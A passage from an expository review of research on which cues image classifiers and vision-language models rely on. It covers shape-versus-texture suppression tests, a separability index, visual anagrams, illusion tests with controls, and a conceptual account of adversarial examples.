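This kind of selection can hide a classifier's reliance on a cue. The invented cow classifier from earlier adds a score for shape to a score for background, and either score alone gives the right answer for 90% of photographs. About 6% of cow photographs have a combined score above 7. Among those with a score of 7, the shape score alone is right 99% of the time and the background score alone is practically always right. A photograph usually scores this high because both cues are strong, so the classifier can lose either one and still answer correctly. An experimenter who tested only these photographs would conclude that the classifier hardly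 relied on either cue.

Burgert and colleagues also ran a test without the selection, on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. On average, a ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. The loss from removing texture was 38 points, nearly double the 20 points for the selected photographs, while the loss from removing local shape rose only from 72 points to 76. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the categories.

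The selection may not be responsible for the whole increase, because the number of categories changed too. A network that mistakes one breed of dog for another is still right with 16 categories but wrong with 1,000, where telling the breeds apart may depend on the texture of the coat. Testing randomly chosen photographs with the 16 categories would show how much each change contributed.

The 16 categories also include several for which texture is of little use, such as boat and car, the examples Kim and colleagues give. The full set includes categories of the opposite kind, such as zebra, spider's web and stone wall, for which the ResNet-50 relied unusually little on local shape.

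### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

A suppression test needs no hybrid pictures, so it works on images for which a shape-texture conflict would make no sense. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of photographs, medical images and satellite images. On photographs, accuracy fell most when they disrupted local shape. On most of the medical datasets, it fell substantially when they removed colour, which carries diagnostic information in stained tissue and skin lesions. On satellite images, the networks relied heavily on texture and less, but still noticeably, on colour. Fields and residential areas have no typical outline when seen from above, so texture is the main cue available.

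In the main comparison, most of the photograph networks had first been trained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks were trained from scratch. This difference in training explains some of the difference in results. Photograph networks trained from scratch were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour than those pretrained on ImageNet. Satellite networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less than those trained from scratch when texture or colour was removed. The broad pattern remained after these changes, so claims about what CNNs rely on need to specify the images as well as the network.

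Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at once from photographs, which tests whether the remaining cue is sufficient. Networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. However, the bilateral filter used to remove texture leaves about half of the fine detail, so the "shape only" images still contained some texture and the comparison probably favours shape.

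### Putting the damage on a common scale

Jiang and colleagues point out that the four measures used to check the alterations can't show whether filtering and shuffling damaged the images equally. For example, moving a whole photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers its edge similarity and gradient correlation, although the object is as easy to recognise as before.

They propose a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how far an alteration blurs the distinction between categories:

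SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(clean)

J measures how well separated the categories are. Each image becomes a point *z*ᵢ in a space of numerical features, and J divides the spread between categories by the spread within them:

J = S_B / S_W

S_B = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²

S_W = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖², where i runs over the images in category k

Here nₖ is the number of images in category k, μₖ is their average position and μ is the average position of all images. The published formula adds a tiny constant to S_W to avoid division by zero. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as well separated as before, and an SDI near 1 means they are hardly separated at all.

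An invented example with one feature and two images per category shows how the index behaves.

| Images | Category A | Category B | S_B | S_W | J | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 36 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Categories move closer | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Images scatter | 0.5, 3.5 | 6.5, 9.5 | 36 | 9 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Everything shifts by 5 | 6, 8 | 12, 14 | 36 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

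In the clean row, the category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5. Each of the four images contributes 3² = 9 to S_B, for a total of 36, and 1² = 1 to S_W, for a total of 4. In the second row, the averages move to 3 and 7, so S_B falls to 16 and SDI is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. The third row has the same SDI, but the averages stay at 2 and 8 and the images are more spread out around them.

Jiang and colleagues obtained their features without a neural network. They shrank each image to 128 × 128 pixels and divided it into 21 overlapping regions: the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths. In each region they used wavelets, small wave-shaped filters, to measure how strongly each colour channel varied at different scales and positions. They compressed these measurements and found up to 15 directions that best separated the 16 categories in the clean images. They put the altered images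 through the same steps.

They weakened texture with Gaussian blur. To weaken shape, they used grid distortion instead of shuffling. Grid distortion moves the points of a grid laid over the image and stretches the picture smoothly between them, so no seams appear. They applied both at many strengths to 800 images, chosen the way Burgert and colleagues chose theirs, and compared results at equal SDI. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Under the method's assumptions, this means the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

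The five ViTs in the study generally kept more accuracy than the CNNs, especially under blur. Jiang and colleagues looked for a similar difference in how well the networks' features predicted brain activity. They used scans of eight people looking at natural photographs to fit a model that predicted each person's brain responses from a network's features. When they gave the network an altered photograph, the predictions became worse, more for CNNs than for ViTs. The brain responses were always to the original photographs, so the result shows that ViT features change less under these alterations, but it doesn't show how people's brains would respond to a blurred or distorted image.

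### What caused the reversal

Matching for SDI seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement between the two studies. Jiang and colleagues also tested each network at one fixed strength of blur and one of distortion, without matching them.

| CNN | Kept under blur | Kept under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |
| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% |
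| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |

Four of the five models already lost more from blur before matching. Matching made EfficientNet do the same, but most of the reversal came from changing the alterations. Each alteration was tested at a single setting, and a weaker blur could have given a different order. The results do show that the reversal can occur without SDI.

In their human experiment, Burgert and colleagues weakened texture with a bilateral filter. Gaussian blur removes more fine detail than this filter, but it also removes more shape, with a gradient correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.86 for the bilateral filter. Some of what the CNNs lost under blur was therefore probably shape.

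At the fixed setting, distortion left an edge similarity of 0.22 and a gradient correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.21 and 0.15 for 6 × 6 shuffling. By these measures, distortion did at least as much damage to shape. Yet the ResNet-50 of Jiang and colleagues kept 72% of its accuracy under distortion, while the two ResNet-50s of Burgert and colleagues kept 28% and 62% under shuffling. The networks and scoring rules may have differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap probably arises because distortion leaves a dog's eyes, ears and paws in roughly the right order, while shuffling rearranges them. Edge similarity falls in both cases because both move the edges.

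SDI may have a version of the same fault. Its wavelet features record where in the image each variation occurs, so moving an ear slightly changes them even if the ear is intact. If SDI therefore overstates the damage from grid distortion, which moves parts of the image while blur does not, then a distorted image is easier to recognise than a blurred one with the same SDI, and a network with no preference for texture would do better on it. Computing SDI for photographs shifted five pixels sideways would help to show how serious the problem is.

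Jiang and colleagues also measured SDI on the same images they had used to find the directions that separate the categories. They kept up to 512 numbers per image and had only 800 images, so these directions probably also reflect chance patterns in those particular photographs. Almost any alteration would disrupt these patterns and raise SDI, whether or not it removed information about the category. Fitting the directions on one set of images and measuring SDI on another would avoid this problem.

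In the last row of the invented example, all four images shift by the same amount, so the categories remain as far apart as before and SDI stays at 0. But a classifier trained on the clean images would have its boundary at 5 and would now assign every image to category B. An alteration that makes all images unfamiliar in the same way can thus ruin a network's accuracy without raising SDI. Blur might well do this, because it removes fine detail from every image.

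Jiang and colleagues tried three other measures of separability and found broadly similar trends, so the choice of formula is less of a concern, though changing it would not correct a fault in the features themselves. The team limits its conclusion to the alterations, networks and features it used.

On present evidence, the basic ResNet-50 depends heavily on having small parts of an object in the right places, and several CNNs suffer more from blur than from smooth stretching. Neither finding shows that shape matters more than texture in general, or the reverse, because the ranking depends on the alterations chosen and the measure used to match them. A fuller test would compare both texture filters with both shape alterations on the same scale. Experimenters could do this by choosing strengths at which each alteration lowers human accuracy by the same amount. The results would then show whether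 a network needs texture more than people do.

### The same pieces arranged into two objects

Another approach rearranges parts of an image instead of removing anything, so it doesn't have to balance two kinds of damage. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tests networks on pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The colours and textures inside the pieces are identical, so a network can tell the animals apart only by how the pieces are arranged.

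The experimenters made the pictures with a diffusion model, a program that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for a wolf with the pieces in the first order and once for an elephant with the pieces in the second. It then put the second estimate back into the first order, combined the two estimates and removed the result from the image. By the last step, the pieces showed a wolf in the first order and an elephant in the second. With nine animals, there were 72 pairs.

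A network scores a point only if it names both animals in a pair:

configural shape score = pairs with both animals correct / all pairs

Someone who guesses at random among nine animals has a 1/81 (1.2%) chance of getting both pictures right. An observer who looks only at the pieces and ignores their order must give the same answer to both pictures, so they never get both right. A network also can't raise its score just by becoming worse at recognizing texture, as it can on the conflict test.

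| Network | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 3% |
| BagNet-33 | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on category labels | 24% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a ViT trained without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with captions | 78% |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), but one gets more than three times as many pairs right as the other. Accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of parts. The best of the 86 networks scored nearly as high as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds.

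*When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract on the same experiment, describes the CNNs and ViTs trained on labels as failing the test. That is too strong for ResNet-50, which scored 17%, far above chance. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so a network that got each picture right 41% of the time, independently, would also score 17%.

Three methods that raise the score on the conflict test, including training on stylised images and adversarial training, had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can evidently learn to rely less on texture without getting better at combining parts into a whole. Across all the networks, the tendency to classify by the object instead of the background correlated more strongly with the anagram score (0.76) than with the conflict score (0.32).

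To test how information about arrangement travels in a ViT, the experimenters restricted the middle layers of DINOv2 so that each patch exchanged information only with patches one or two steps away. The anagram score fell sharply, but it hardly changed when they instead allowed exchange only with more distant patches. DINOv2 therefore needs longer-distance connections to name the animals, as one would expect if it combines parts from different places.

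Rearranging the pieces creates one new local cue, the joins between neighbours. A network might recognise an elephant from how two pieces meet, without using the overall arrangement. This is less likely because the BagNets, which can process areas that span a join but can't relate distant parts, scored close to chance. Their scores don't rule out a network that uses two or three neighbouring pieces at a time.

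Unfamiliar style is a more serious concern. The pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, while ResNet-50 learned from photographs, and CNNs often do badly on drawings, so style could partly explain its low score. A suitable control would be ordinary paintings of the same animals in the same style, not made from shared pieces. Some evidence suggests that style is not the whole explanation. In the last layer of ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, a ViT that scored 78%, the similarity depended on the animal and not on the shared pieces.

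Two pictures can have identical pixels and still differ in other respects. In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) studied how seeing something as alive affects people's attention and memory. They used anagrams, such as a picture that looks like a dog one way up and like a boot when rotated. In its assessment of the first version, the journal eLife warned that the arrangement of parts might still differ in ways that affected people before they recognised the object. In its assessment of the revised version, eLife found that Boger and Firestone had controlled tightly for such properties. The same concern applies to the wolf and the elephant, whose outlines may differ in roundness or length. A network that used only that difference could name some of the animals correctly without recognising how their parts fit together.

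## Visual illusions and grouping displays, with control images

In a visual illusion, people see something that differs from what is in the picture. For example, two equal lines look unequal, or a white disk seems to contain a black smudge. Illusions are an attractive way to probe a network because many different computations can produce a correct answer, but fewer would produce the same error. A network that makes the same error as people may therefore be computing something similar.

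However, a network can make the same error as people for a different reason. Funke and colleagues give the example of the rotating snakes, a still pattern that appears to turn. Watanabe and colleagues (2018) reproduced the illusion in a network, but people need small eye movements or blinks to see it, and the network simulated neither.

Classifiers also output only a score for each of their categories. They give no measure of brightness or length, and they have no category for "white disk with a smudge in it". An experimenter therefore has to choose a readout, a rule for turning the network's numbers into a claim about perception.

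### Choosing a readout

One readout treats a layer's activations for each image as the coordinates of a point and measures the distance between points. If people see a white disk as partly black, the picture with white disks should be closer to one with black disks than to one with grey disks.

Such a pattern might also have causes unrelated to the illusion. A stricter test repeats the measurement on control images, which keep most of the display but do not produce the illusion, and counts only the difference between the two results.

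A third option is to train a new output layer that converts the activations into the judgement of interest, such as which of two disks is larger. This gives an explicit answer, but the new layer may use information that the original classifier ignores.

The choice of readout can reverse the conclusion about whether a network has an illusion. In *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, a conference abstract with preliminary results, Jang and Sinha (2025) tested ImageNet-trained networks on size illusions, including the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disk looks smaller when large disks surround it. The responses at the disk's location followed its physical size, regardless of the surroundings. But when Jang and Sinha decoded the pattern of activity across many units, they found human-like errors in the deeper layers.

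### The scintillating grid

The scintillating grid has white disks where grey bars cross on a black background. As people move their eyes over it, black smudges seem to flicker inside the disks. Sun and Dekel (2021), in *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, tested two CNNs, VGG-19 and ResNet-101. They darkened the disks from white to black in 20 equal steps and compared each image with the original:

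r(μ) = Σₖ |aₖ(μ) − aₖ(1)|

Here μ is the brightness of the disks, from 1 (white) to 0 (black), and aₖ is the activation of unit k, usually in the network's last fully connected layer. R is r divided by its average over all brightness levels.

If the network only tracked brightness, R would keep rising as the disks darkened. Sun and Dekel took a fall in R as the sign of an illusion and measured its size:

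d(μ) = (highest R at brightness μ or above) − R(μ)

If R reached 1.4 at middle grey and dropped to 1.1 at black, for example, d would be 0.3 at black.

They used 375 versions of the grid, which differed in the number of bars, the size of the disks and the position of the pattern. In VGG-19, R peaked on average at a brightness of 0.45 and then fell, so the network represented white disks as more similar to black ones than to certain greys. The fall was smaller with wavy bars or larger disks, both of which weaken the illusion for people. On average, R did not fall when the experimenters removed the bars or moved them away from the disks, which largely abolishes the illusion. ResNet-101 gave similar results. In both networks, the effect was almost zero in the early layers and grew in the middle ones.

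The comparison with people is weak because only the two authors rated the illusion's strength. On one version of the grid, their ratings reached half of the maximum at a disk brightness of 0.45. The networks' deviations reached half of the maximum with darker disks, at a brightness of 0.3 for VGG-19 and 0.2 for ResNet-101.

A simpler explanation also needs to be ruled out. The bars have a brightness of 0.5, so middle-grey disks almost disappear into them. A grid with no visible disks might well be further from the original than a grid with black disks, even if the network has nothing like an illusion. Removing or moving the bars does not test this explanation, because the disks then lie on black and fade only when they are dark.

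The wavy bars are a better control because the effect was weaker even though the disks still lay on grey. Sun and Dekel also drew a thin, lighter ring around each disk to preserve its shape, and tested disks on a plain grey background. The plain background gave significantly different results from the grid. Fading may still explain part of the effect, but they concluded that it does not account for all of it.

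### Fifty-one models and a stricter score

Kraus, Verkerk and Keemink (2025), in *Comparing Brain-Score and ImageNet performance with responses to the scintillating grid illusion*, extended the test to 51 models and built the controls into the score. They measured distance by how weakly two sets of activations correlate. For each set of images, they found the peak distance and added up the drops below it at all darker levels. This total, D, gives the score:

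illusion strength = average D for illusion images − average D for control images

Subtracting the control results matters for networks such as EfficientNetB6. Its distances rose and fell for the grid, but they did the same for the controls, so it showed at most a weak illusion. Without the subtraction, the whole effect would have counted as an illusion.

Of the 51 models, 41 responded significantly more strongly to the illusion than to the controls. The exceptions included seven of the ten transformers without convolution. Illusion strength was almost unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of −0.06) and only weakly related to Brain-Score (−0.15), a benchmark that compares models with measurements of brains and behaviour.

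Kraus and colleagues suggest that Brain-Score may be missing something important about vision, but the problem may instead be their own score. Both of their controls, one without bars and one with the disks moved off the bars, show the disks on black. Subtracting the controls therefore does not remove the effect of grey disks fading into grey bars, which may account for some of the 41 positive results. Adding the wavy bars or the plain grey background to the controls would help settle this.

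### Effects that appear with training, and effects that never do

A single illusion could match by chance, so it is useful to test many effects on the same networks. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, restated 13 known effects as comparisons of distances or responses. One was the Thatcher effect, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when upright but fairly normal when the whole picture is inverted. In terms of distance, the normal and altered faces are further apart when upright:

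Thatcher index = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

A positive index matches human perception. Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel gives an index of exactly zero, because inverting both does not change the differences between their pixels. A positive index must therefore come from how the network processes the faces.

Jacob and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet and, for comparison, a VGG-16 with random weights. The table covers the main effects known from human perception.

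| Effect in people | Untrained VGG-16 | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| A change in a large shape stands out more than a change in the small shapes that form it | Present | 0 of 5 |
| Left-right mirror images look more alike than upside-down ones | Absent | 5 of 5 |
| The difference between two lines depends on their relative lengths (Weber's law) | Absent | 5 of 5 |
| Objects are harder to recognise in unlikely scenes | Absent | 5 of 5 |
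| Thatcher effect | Absent | 1 of 5 |
| Differences in 3D shape stand out more than equivalent flat differences | Absent | 0 of 5 |
| Partly hidden objects look similar to the same objects in full view | Absent | 0 of 5 |
| An object cut at its natural joints looks more like the original than one cut elsewhere | Absent | 0 of 5 |

The result in the first row is the most surprising, because training removed a human-like effect. The untrained network gave more weight to the large shape, while the trained ones gave more weight to the small shapes. Jacob and colleagues suggest that networks rely on fine detail because they have to distinguish ImageNet's many similar dog breeds, but did not test this. CNNs can use the large shape, since Hermann and colleagues had trained them to name large letters built from small ones.

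The kind of training also matters. The Thatcher effect was absent from the final layer of the ordinary VGG-16 but strong in a version trained to recognise faces. Training that rarely requires a network to tell upright faces apart does little to make it respond differently to upright and inverted ones.

The untrained network also shows that a match can be meaningless. In monkeys, a neuron's response to two objects together is typically the average of its responses to each one alone. The untrained network followed this rule perfectly, and the trained one followed it less closely. But the untrained network's responses to any two natural images had a correlation of 0.98. Because it responded to everything in nearly the same way, its response to two objects together would be close to the average of its responses to each one anyway. Jacob and colleagues therefore did not count this as a match.

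An effect counted as present only if it appeared in the last fully connected layer. Some effects appeared in earlier layers but did not last. The preference for natural joints, for example, appeared in VGG-16's middle layers and then reversed. The table is therefore a fair guide to the effects in the last layer, but it leaves out those found only in earlier layers.

Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in the conference abstract *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, studied illusory contours, the edges people see where surrounding shapes only suggest them. They fixed the pixels of the surrounding shapes and adjusted the rest of the image until it produced the same internal response in a network as the original. The suggested shape became visible when they used the early layers of several trained CNNs, but not when they used untrained networks or control images.

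The controls make it unlikely that the method draws shapes everywhere. But the reconstruction shows only that a picture with a visible shape can produce nearly the same internal response in the network as the original picture, which contains no contour. It doesn't show that the network perceives the shape.

### Training a network to judge tilt

In *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye's Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024) trained networks on a new task to obtain explicit answers. In the oblique grating, small black and white diamonds make horizontal bars look tilted. The experimenters made 144 versions from 12 colours, six diamond sizes and two diamond arrangements. For each version, 23 people rotated four plain bars until the tilt matched what they saw.

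The average perceived tilt was between 0 and 0.8 degrees. Zhang and colleagues labelled the 55 images above 0.4 degrees "with illusion" and the other 89 "no illusion". They then further trained eight pretrained networks on 24,000 images of bars that really were tilted, using the same threshold to separate the two categories. They tested the networks on the illusion images, in which every bar was horizontal, and took a network to have the illusion if it classified these images as people did.

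ResNet-101 matched the human labels on 90.3% of the images, and six other networks matched them on 74% to 88%. All seven did significantly better than networks trained on shuffled labels. VGG-19 scored 61.8%, the same as a network that always answered "no illusion" (89 of 144). VGG-19 had responded to the scintillating grid much as ResNet-101 did, so a network can show one illusion without showing another.

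The networks may have scored highly by using colour and diamond size rather than tilt. Five of the 12 colours never produced a tilt above 0.4 degrees. With the other seven, the tilt generally exceeded 0.4 degrees for the four smaller diamond sizes but not for the two larger ones. A rule based only on colour and diamond size would therefore classify nearly all 144 images correctly. The scores are evidence of an illusion only if the networks could not have learned that rule, which requires colour and diamond size to vary independently of tilt in the training images. Test images with the same colours and sizes, but with the diamonds arranged so that people see no tilt, would check this directly.

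Zhang and colleagues also retrained every layer of each network, not just the output layer. Their result therefore concerns what these designs can learn about tilt. It does not show that the original ImageNet classifiers represented the bars as tilted, let alone used tilt to recognise objects.

### Closed and open contours

Grouping displays test whether an observer combines separate elements into a whole. People readily see a ring of line segments as one closed shape, which is thought to require combining information from distant parts of the image. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Funke and colleagues used such a display to test whether a CNN does the same.

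Each image in the main experiment contained a figure made of three to nine straight segments, either closed or with a gap. Between 10 and 25 distractors, called flankers, surrounded the figure, each made of one or two segments. Every closed image had a matching open image with the same flankers and almost the same figure, which made the two categories hard to tell apart by general properties such as the amount of black.

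People saw two images in succession, each for a tenth of a second, and chose the one with the closed figure. They had a short practice session and received feedback after every trial. The network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, learned from 14,000 labelled images and judged one image at a time. Its higher accuracy therefore does not show that it was better than people at perceiving closure.

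The experimenters then tested the network on 15 new kinds of image without retraining it. It performed well on curved figures up to 100 pixels across, figures with more segments, and images without flankers. Its accuracy dropped moderately for larger curved figures and for lines with hard edges instead of slightly smoothed ones. It fell close to chance when curved lines were dashed, and it also failed on new line colours and widths, as described earlier. The experimenters chose the best decision threshold for each kind of image, so an unsuitable threshold did not cause these failures.

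A network that had learned a general rule about closure should not depend on line width. But the task hardly required global grouping, since BagNet-33 did well using only small image patches.

BagNet-33 adds up a score from each patch, so the experimenters could see which patches mattered. An open figure has two loose ends, but flankers have them too, so a loose end alone doesn't show that the figure is open. The flankers' segments were all at least 32 pixels long, but segments in the main figure could be shorter. A loose end on a short segment therefore indicated an open figure, even though the experimenters had matched the twins carefully.

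One of the 15 sets gives the clearest evidence that ResNet-50 did not rely heavily on the same cue. In this set, each two-segment flanker had one long and one short segment, so closed images also contained short segments with loose ends. BagNet-33 failed on this set, but ResNet-50 still did well. What ResNet-50 did use remains unknown. The tests establish at most that its method worked for many shapes and depended on how the lines were drawn.

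### The checklist applied to illusions

Funke and colleagues drew up a five-point checklist for comparing people and machines: isolate the mechanism, align the conditions, separate what is necessary from what is sufficient, test whether the result generalises, and resist human bias. The closed-contour case illustrates human bias. A network may solve the task without following the outline, but people can easily assume that it follows the outline because they do.

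Funke and colleagues illustrate necessary and sufficient mechanisms with the task of judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) had found that small CNNs struggled with this task, while a version with an attention mechanism did not, and inferred that feedback is probably important for such tasks. Funke and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback, and it exceeded 90% on all 23 problems in a standard set, including the same-different ones. Feedback may therefore help with the task but is not necessary for it. By the same reasoning, a network that shows a human illusion need not produce it by the mechanism that people use.

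A comparison can show a false difference between people and machines if the test conditions are not matched. Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until people could no longer recognise them. At the final step, the proportion of people who were right dropped by 0.71, but the machines' accuracy on the same crops dropped by only 0.14. However, the crops had been chosen by human performance. When Funke and colleagues instead searched for the smallest crops that BagNet-33 could recognise, the network's confidence in the right answer dropped by 0.99 on average. They could use only three of the nine original photographs, because the network did not recognise the others even in full. A larger set from ImageNet also produced a large drop. Recognition therefore drops sharply for both people and the network, but at different crops.

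Researchers choose illusion displays for their effect on people. A network may have strong illusions of its own that nobody has looked for, so a weak response to the scintillating grid does not show that it perceives images more accurately than people do.

### Remembered answers in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images in words, so an experimenter can ask them whether two lines are the same length. But these models have also learned from large amounts of text, which may include descriptions of famous illusions, so they can answer from memory. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called VI-Probe to distinguish answers based on the image from answers based on memory.

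It covers 27 classic illusions. For each, the experimenters made altered versions that reversed the correct answer, for example by making one of two equal disks visibly larger. They also made matched controls of the original and altered versions without the elements that cause the illusion. A model received credit only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?".

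| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

Averaging GPT-5's two illusion scores gives 48%, which looks like guessing. In fact, it nearly always gave the textbook answer, even when the picture contradicted it. The controls show that memory is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5 also missed about half of the real differences when nothing in the picture suggested an illusion. Sun and colleagues express the comparison as a ratio:

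R = |drop on illusion images| / |drop on control images|

For GPT-5, this ratio was 87.3 / 44.3, or 1.97, so the alteration hurt its performance about twice as much when the picture looked like a famous illusion. Claude Opus 4.1 had a ratio of 1.01, which shows no sign of an additional effect by this measure. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a ratio of 0.13, mainly because it did badly on the illusion images even before they were altered.

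An instruction to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered size illusions by 64 points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. The instruction may instead have made the model more inclined to answer "different", which would raise accuracy on the altered illusions and lower it on the originals even if the model used the image no better. The tested models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to later ones, but tests of any model need altered versions and controls.

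### Representation and classification

Testing a plain classifier with an illusion shows a property of its representation, but does not by itself show that the classifier uses that property as a cue. A distance between activations usually weights every unit equally, while the classification may depend heavily on some units and hardly at all on others.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the classifier answers "cow" if the first unit's activation is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Image A produces the activations (2, 0), image B (2, 5) and image C (−1, 0). A and B are 5 apart but get the same answer, while A and C are only 3 apart and get different answers. An illusion that appeared only in the second unit would be present in the representation but would never affect the classifier's answer.

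Sun and Dekel used a layer of VGG-19 that is closer to the decision, because it contains one score for each ImageNet category. But many of these scores can change without changing which one is highest. A grid of disks also has no correct category, so its classification would reveal little about how the network recognises dogs or trucks.

To test whether an illusion affects classification, an experimenter would have to design images in which the network's answer could depend on the illusion. For example, illusory contours could form the outline of a bottle. The control images would differ only in the rotation of the surrounding shapes, which would make the outline disappear. If the network answered "bottle" more often for the images with the illusory outline, that outline would be a sufficient cue for the network. A suppression test would still be needed to determine whether the network relies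 on the same process in ordinary photographs, where most outlines are physically present.

Of the results in this group, the effect of unlikely scenes comes closest to such a test, because Jacob and colleagues counted VGG-16's answers as well as measuring distances. Its accuracy fell by 27 percentage points when objects appeared in the wrong setting, compared with 13 or 14 for people in two earlier studies. This identifies the background as a cue, but the background is physically in the picture and involves no illusion.

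## Adversarial examples as evidence of what networks and people respond to

Adversarial examples are pictures that researchers alter or build so that a network makes an error people would not make. Later experiments found that the patterns in these pictures can carry real information about an image's category, and that people are slightly sensitive to some of them. These findings support a more limited conclusion than the one many people drew when they took adversarial examples as proof that networks respond to cues that mean nothing to a human observer.

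Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, distinguish two kinds of adversarial image. A perturbed image is an ordinary picture with a small alteration that changes the network's label, for instance from "daisy" to "jaguar". A fooling image is a synthetic pattern that a network labels with confidence even though it shows no familiar object. For example, a network may label a set of slanting lines "baseball" and a pattern like coloured television static "armadillo".

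A perturbed photograph is an extreme cue conflict. The visible flower and the added pattern indicate different categories, and the network's label matches the pattern. A fooling image contains no object, so it shows that a pattern alone can be enough to produce a label.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model shows how changes too small to see can alter a label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in 2014. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and answers "dog" if the total is positive:

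score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. Let the values run from 0 to 1, and let the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. Moving one value by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, changes the score by only about 0.00004. But if every value moves in the direction of its weight (up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative), the changes all add up:

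change in score = (1/255) × Σ |wᵢ| = 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

Classifiers often turn a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A shift of 5.9 can move an image's score from −3 to 2.9, which raises the probability of "dog" from 5% to 95%.

If the values move by the same amount in random directions, most of the changes cancel. With weights that are all 0.01 in size, the score then typically shifts by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than when the changes line up with the weights. This is why ordinary noise of the same strength has so little effect. Experimenters can also use a flipped copy of a perturbation as a matched control, since it is just as strong but no longer lines up with the weights. Aligned changes have less effect in smaller images. With the same weights, they would shift the score by only 0.12 in an image of 32 × 32 pixels.

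A deep network's scores respond roughly linearly to small changes in an image, even though the network as a whole is not linear. The effective weights differ from image to image, so each photograph needs its own perturbation. This argument holds even if the weights reflect nothing real about dogs.

### Patterns that predict the category

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns reflect something real. They perturbed a photograph of, say, a dog until a network answered "cat", and then labelled the picture "cat". They built a whole training set this way, choosing the new categories at random so that the visible object gave no clue to the label, and to a person the labels look wrong. They then trained a new network on these images alone, and it correctly classified many ordinary photographs.

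Only the perturbations in the training images matched the labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict the category. Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) describes them as features that predict a category but are highly sensitive to small perturbations of the image.

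The experiment does not show that people could never use patterns of this kind. A perturbation towards "cat" might include a trace of an ear or fur that is too faint for people to notice but strong enough for a network to learn from.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied in 2020 that the patterns may be artefacts of the way a system processes an image rather than properties of the objects in it. He compared them to lens flare in a photograph, which is not an object in the scene but does indicate where the sun is. Because an artefact can also predict the category, the result of Ilyas and colleagues does not settle whether the patterns are properties of the objects.

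Perturbations computed on one network often change the labels given by networks with a different design or different training images, and sometimes those given by classifiers that are not neural networks. This is some evidence that the perturbations do not depend on artefacts of one particular network. But the different training sets may share quirks of cameras and image files, so the perturbations could still depend on artefacts of the photographs themselves.

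### What a changed label shows about the network

A changed label shows that the network is sensitive to the perturbation, but not that it relies on the same pattern in ordinary photographs. Suppose, in the linear example, that every training and test photograph has the same grey border, which takes up half of the pixel values. The border adds the same amount to every score, so it can't help the classifier tell photographs apart, and accuracy would not depend on it. Yet if the border's weights are of average size, a perturbation confined to the border could shift the score by 2.95, enough to change many labels.

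Ilyas and colleagues provided part of the evidence that networks rely on these patterns. They showed that the patterns vary with the category in ordinary photographs, and that a second network could classify photographs after learning from the patterns. These results do not measure how much accuracy the first network would lose without the patterns.

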